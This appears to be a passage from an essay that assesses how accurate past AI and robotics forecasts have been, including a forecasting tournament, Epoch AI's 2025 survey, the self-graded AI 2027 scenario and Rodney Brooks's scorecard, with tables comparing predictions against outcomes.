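In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated how AI would do in several tests. AI improved much faster than most of them expected. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. In 2026 the Institute concluded that the typical expert on its current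 panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

Robots have also surprised sceptics, as when they did most of Holson's first household tasks sooner than he expected.

A survey at the start of 2025 produced better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened by the end of that year.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
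|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
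| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual level, and the one for revenue was little more than half the true figure. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple. From the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, that would have given a forecast of at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

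The participants weren't typical, since most had some background in AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Participants who expected this sooner predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show which group is right about jobs. People who agree on next year's test scores may still disagree about what work an agent with a high score could do.

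Forecasts of the number of robots have been quite accurate when they came from people who don't make robots. In spring 2025 Bank of America forecast that manufacturers would ship 18,000 humanoids that year. That matched JPMorgan's later estimate but was about 38% higher than the roughly 13,000 counted by the research firm Omdia. Because the forecast was of sales, its accuracy isn't evidence of how much work the robots did.

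The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich and others, made the opposite mistake to Musk's. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find paying uses for them. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says that investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. More than a third of the 2025 total came from a single deal, which valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value nineteen months earlier. The size of the increase is uncertain. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the consultants Bain & Company estimated 2024 investment at $2.5 billion, though even on that figure investment didn't fall in 2025.

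The report explains that it treated customers' demand for humanoids and investors' willingness to fund them as one question. It may still be right that customers have little use for humanoids, but investors were willing to pay for years of development before anyone knew. Rising investment is therefore poor evidence that robots can do a job, though it does fund more attempts.

### Grading *AI 2027*

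The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, and the group has graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The group raised that estimate to nearer 75% in July 2026.

To get the first figure, they scored the pace of each numerical prediction, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario, and then combined the averages for each category. A simple average of all 15 predictions would already have been 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than what AI can do.

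The individual results vary widely. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The scenario's leading company is valued at $500 billion in June, a level OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction and that the valuation had roughly caught up.

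Even at 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario placed in 2027, its final year, would be delayed by only about 11 to 18 months. They were due 21 to 33 months after publication and would instead happen after 32 to 51 months, between the end of 2027 and mid-2029. At 75% of the pace, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The forecasters thought the delay would be longer, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down.

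The authors graded their own work, and some of the grades depend on choices another grader might have made differently. For example, the length of coding tasks AI could do grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, got a low grade mainly because they later lowered their estimate of its starting value.

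The scenario forecast an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of a similar measure was close, with AI making research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If METR is right, the scenario's uplift forecast was more accurate in its second year than in its first.

They also found most of the descriptive predictions on pace. In the scenario, the agents of 2025 were impressive in selected examples but unreliable and expensive, and companies found uses for them anyway. That was a good description of the year, though also a fairly safe prediction. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors had accepted that a detailed story was less likely to be true than a vague one, because it gives people something specific to examine.

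The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had forecast the next five years of AI in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten, he got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI-written propaganda he expected didn't appear.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has kept one of the longest public records. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has never changed their wording. After eight years he judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

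He lists several misses. He expected a conversational agent that remembers long-term context to be in use by 2025, and thinks language models still lack the memory for it. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American sales in 2025, so the 30% share he predicted looks unlikely for years. He also hoped for more research into robots that help old people to wash or get out of bed, but nobody has shown a robot that does either task dependably. He didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches.

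The wording of his predictions makes his score look better. Most of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and he counts these as correct unless the event comes early, even if it comes ten years late or never. For example, he counts his prediction about electric cars as correct because it said no earlier than 2027, even though he calls it wildly optimistic. The few predictions with a "by" date are a stricter test, and he has missed some of them. He expected frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused.

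His biggest error in the other direction was about driverless taxis, the subject most like household robots. In 2018 he predicted that no large American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, he writes, "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't accept it as a miss and puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because people help the cars remotely and the car sometimes chooses another stopping place.

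Whether that is fair depends on who is judging. Brooks was wrong from the point of view of a passenger, who gets a ride without a driver, but closer to the truth for an investor who expected to save the whole cost of drivers, since Waymo still pays people to help the cars. The same question will come up when a company announces an autonomous kitchen robot that still needs an operator in another country.

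In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed the definition for another forecast, that 50 large cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. Services with remote help now count, which makes it easier to prove him wrong. He still expects to be right, because Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. In the same post he marked seven predictions as correct before their dates, including two about robots that he thinks cannot arrive by 2028. Marking them early seems safe, but he is judging his own forecasts.

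Brooks is also careful about what he predicts. He nearly included a forecast that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew little about the subject. That was sensible, but it shows how much a forecaster's record depends on which forecasts he leaves out.

### Do deployment forecasts come too early and test forecasts too late?

Many people who follow AI believe that it passes tests sooner than expected but changes work later than expected. The forecasts above give this some support.

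| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | |
| Simon and Newell: computer is world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too early |
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet | At least 41 years too early |
| Superforecasters: AI reaches gold standard in mathematics | 2022 | 2035 (median) | 2025 | 10 years too late |
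| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 2024 | 2025 | Mostly false | At least a year too early |
| Survey: 62% on Cybench | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| Huang: humanoids match human ability | January 2026 | End of 2026 | No sign of it in December | Too early |
| **Deployment** | | | | |
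| Urmson: no need for his son to drive | 2015 | 2019 | Driverless taxis in a few cities | At least 7 years too early |
| Ford: ride-hailing car with no steering wheel | 2016 | 2021 | Partner shut down in 2022 | At least 5 years too early |
| Lyft: most rides self-driving | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet | At least 5 years too early |
| Brooks: flexible driverless taxis | 2018 | No earlier than 2032 | By 2025, with remote help | About 8 years too late, or still open on his definition |
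| Altman: agents join the workforce | January 2025 | 2025 | Mainly in programming | Too vague to measure |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Probably at least 8 months too early |
| **Production** | | | | |
| Musk: Optimus production starts | 2022 | 2023 | October 2026 | About 3 years too early |
| Musk: 5,000 Optimus robots | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Hundreds by summer, no official count | Probably far too high |
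| Bank of America: 18,000 humanoids shipped | Spring 2025 | End of 2025 | 13,000 to 18,000 | Up to 38% too high |
| **Investment and revenue** | | | | |
| State of AI Report: humanoid funding falls | 2024 | 2025 | Rose to about $3 billion | Wrong direction |
| Survey: three AI companies earn $16 billion a year | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Little over half the true figure |
| *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion | April 2025 | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |

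Most of the deployment forecasts were too early, but executives made nearly all of them. The clearest example of a test forecast that was too late comes from superforecasters, who had nothing to sell. The difference in the table could therefore be mostly due to who made the forecasts, rather than whether they were about deployment or tests.

A better test of the rule is to compare different forecasts by the same people. Kokotajlo's 2021 post fits the rule, because the Diplomacy result came sooner than he expected and the propaganda he predicted didn't appear. *AI 2027* contradicts it, because its forecast of a test score was too high and its forecast of revenue was slightly too low. The 2025 survey doesn't fit either, since participants predicted test results well but badly underestimated revenue. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018,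 of which 33 came true and another 13 partly did. Ten of its 18 predictions about research came true, as did seven of its 11 about industry, but the sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful.

A forecast's accuracy seems to depend more on whether the event requires a machine to do a whole job without help. Revenue can grow quickly while every agent still needs a supervisor, because customers pay for partial help. The State of AI Report wrongly predicted that a large retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents by 2026, which depended on shoppers handing over the whole purchase. Ford's forecast likewise required a car with no driver. A company that had promised in 2016 only to make driving easier would have been right within a few years.

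Long forecasts also tend to miss by more than short ones. The survey's participants were forecasting only one year ahead, on tests whose scores were already rising, so they could extend the trend. Simon had no such trend to extend, and nobody had yet built a machine that did even a small share of human work.

### How much does a poor record count?

Lists of failed forecasts make forecasters look worse than they are, because people remember bold failures. They rarely quote the many researchers of 1965 who made no forecast or who said that human-level machines would take a century. People also remember successes selectively. If a thousand people publish a scenario and each has a 1% chance of being mostly right, about ten will seem to have exceptional foresight. The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is still impressive because he made so many specific claims, but it would be more surprising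 if readers had picked him out beforehand.

The track record also has a bias that better record-keeping can't remove. Until machines can do any human work, every forecast of that event whose date has passed must have been too early. This would be true even in the year before such machines arrived. A forecast of 2060 may be far too late, but nobody can show that until the event happens. Forecasts of test results and sales are more useful for judging forecasters, because those events happen often enough to reveal errors in both directions.

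Vague forecasts like Altman's are hard to judge, and having twenty of them wouldn't help. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a more specific forecast, which gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. That is only weak evidence against the forecaster, because four in ten such forecasts should fail, but with twenty of them we could tell whether his percentages were accurate.

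Commercial interest affects how much one should learn from a claim. In an invented example, somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a good kitchen robot will go on sale within three years. Then a robot company says that it will have one by then. Suppose that companies say this 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The chance rises to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 11%

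so the announcement is almost worthless. If a forecaster who says such things 60% of the time when they are true, and only 10% of the time when they are false, makes the same claim, the chance rises to 40%. On these figures the company's announcement isn't evidence against the robot either. A listener who lowered the chance below 10% because Musk had been wrong before would be making a mistake of her own.

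Failed forecasts are stronger evidence against a new forecast when it repeats the same argument. Simon saw programs that could do a few difficult things and expected the rest to follow soon, and the component argument has a similar form. Self-driving companies had working cameras, maps and motors by 2016, but Waymo took much longer to make them work together reliably than its rivals had promised. These cases are a good reason to distrust a date inferred from the fact that the parts exist.

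But the earlier failed forecasts don't show that the argument for short timelines is wrong this time. Simon's programs couldn't read an invoice, and no company paid for them by the hour, whereas today's agents do part of a clerk's job and have paying customers. Anyone who thinks the rest of the job will take decades needs a reason that applies to today's agents, such as their poor memory. Likewise, Brooks's mistake about taxis doesn't show whether a robot needs a sense of touch to find a fork in soapy water, which engineers can test.
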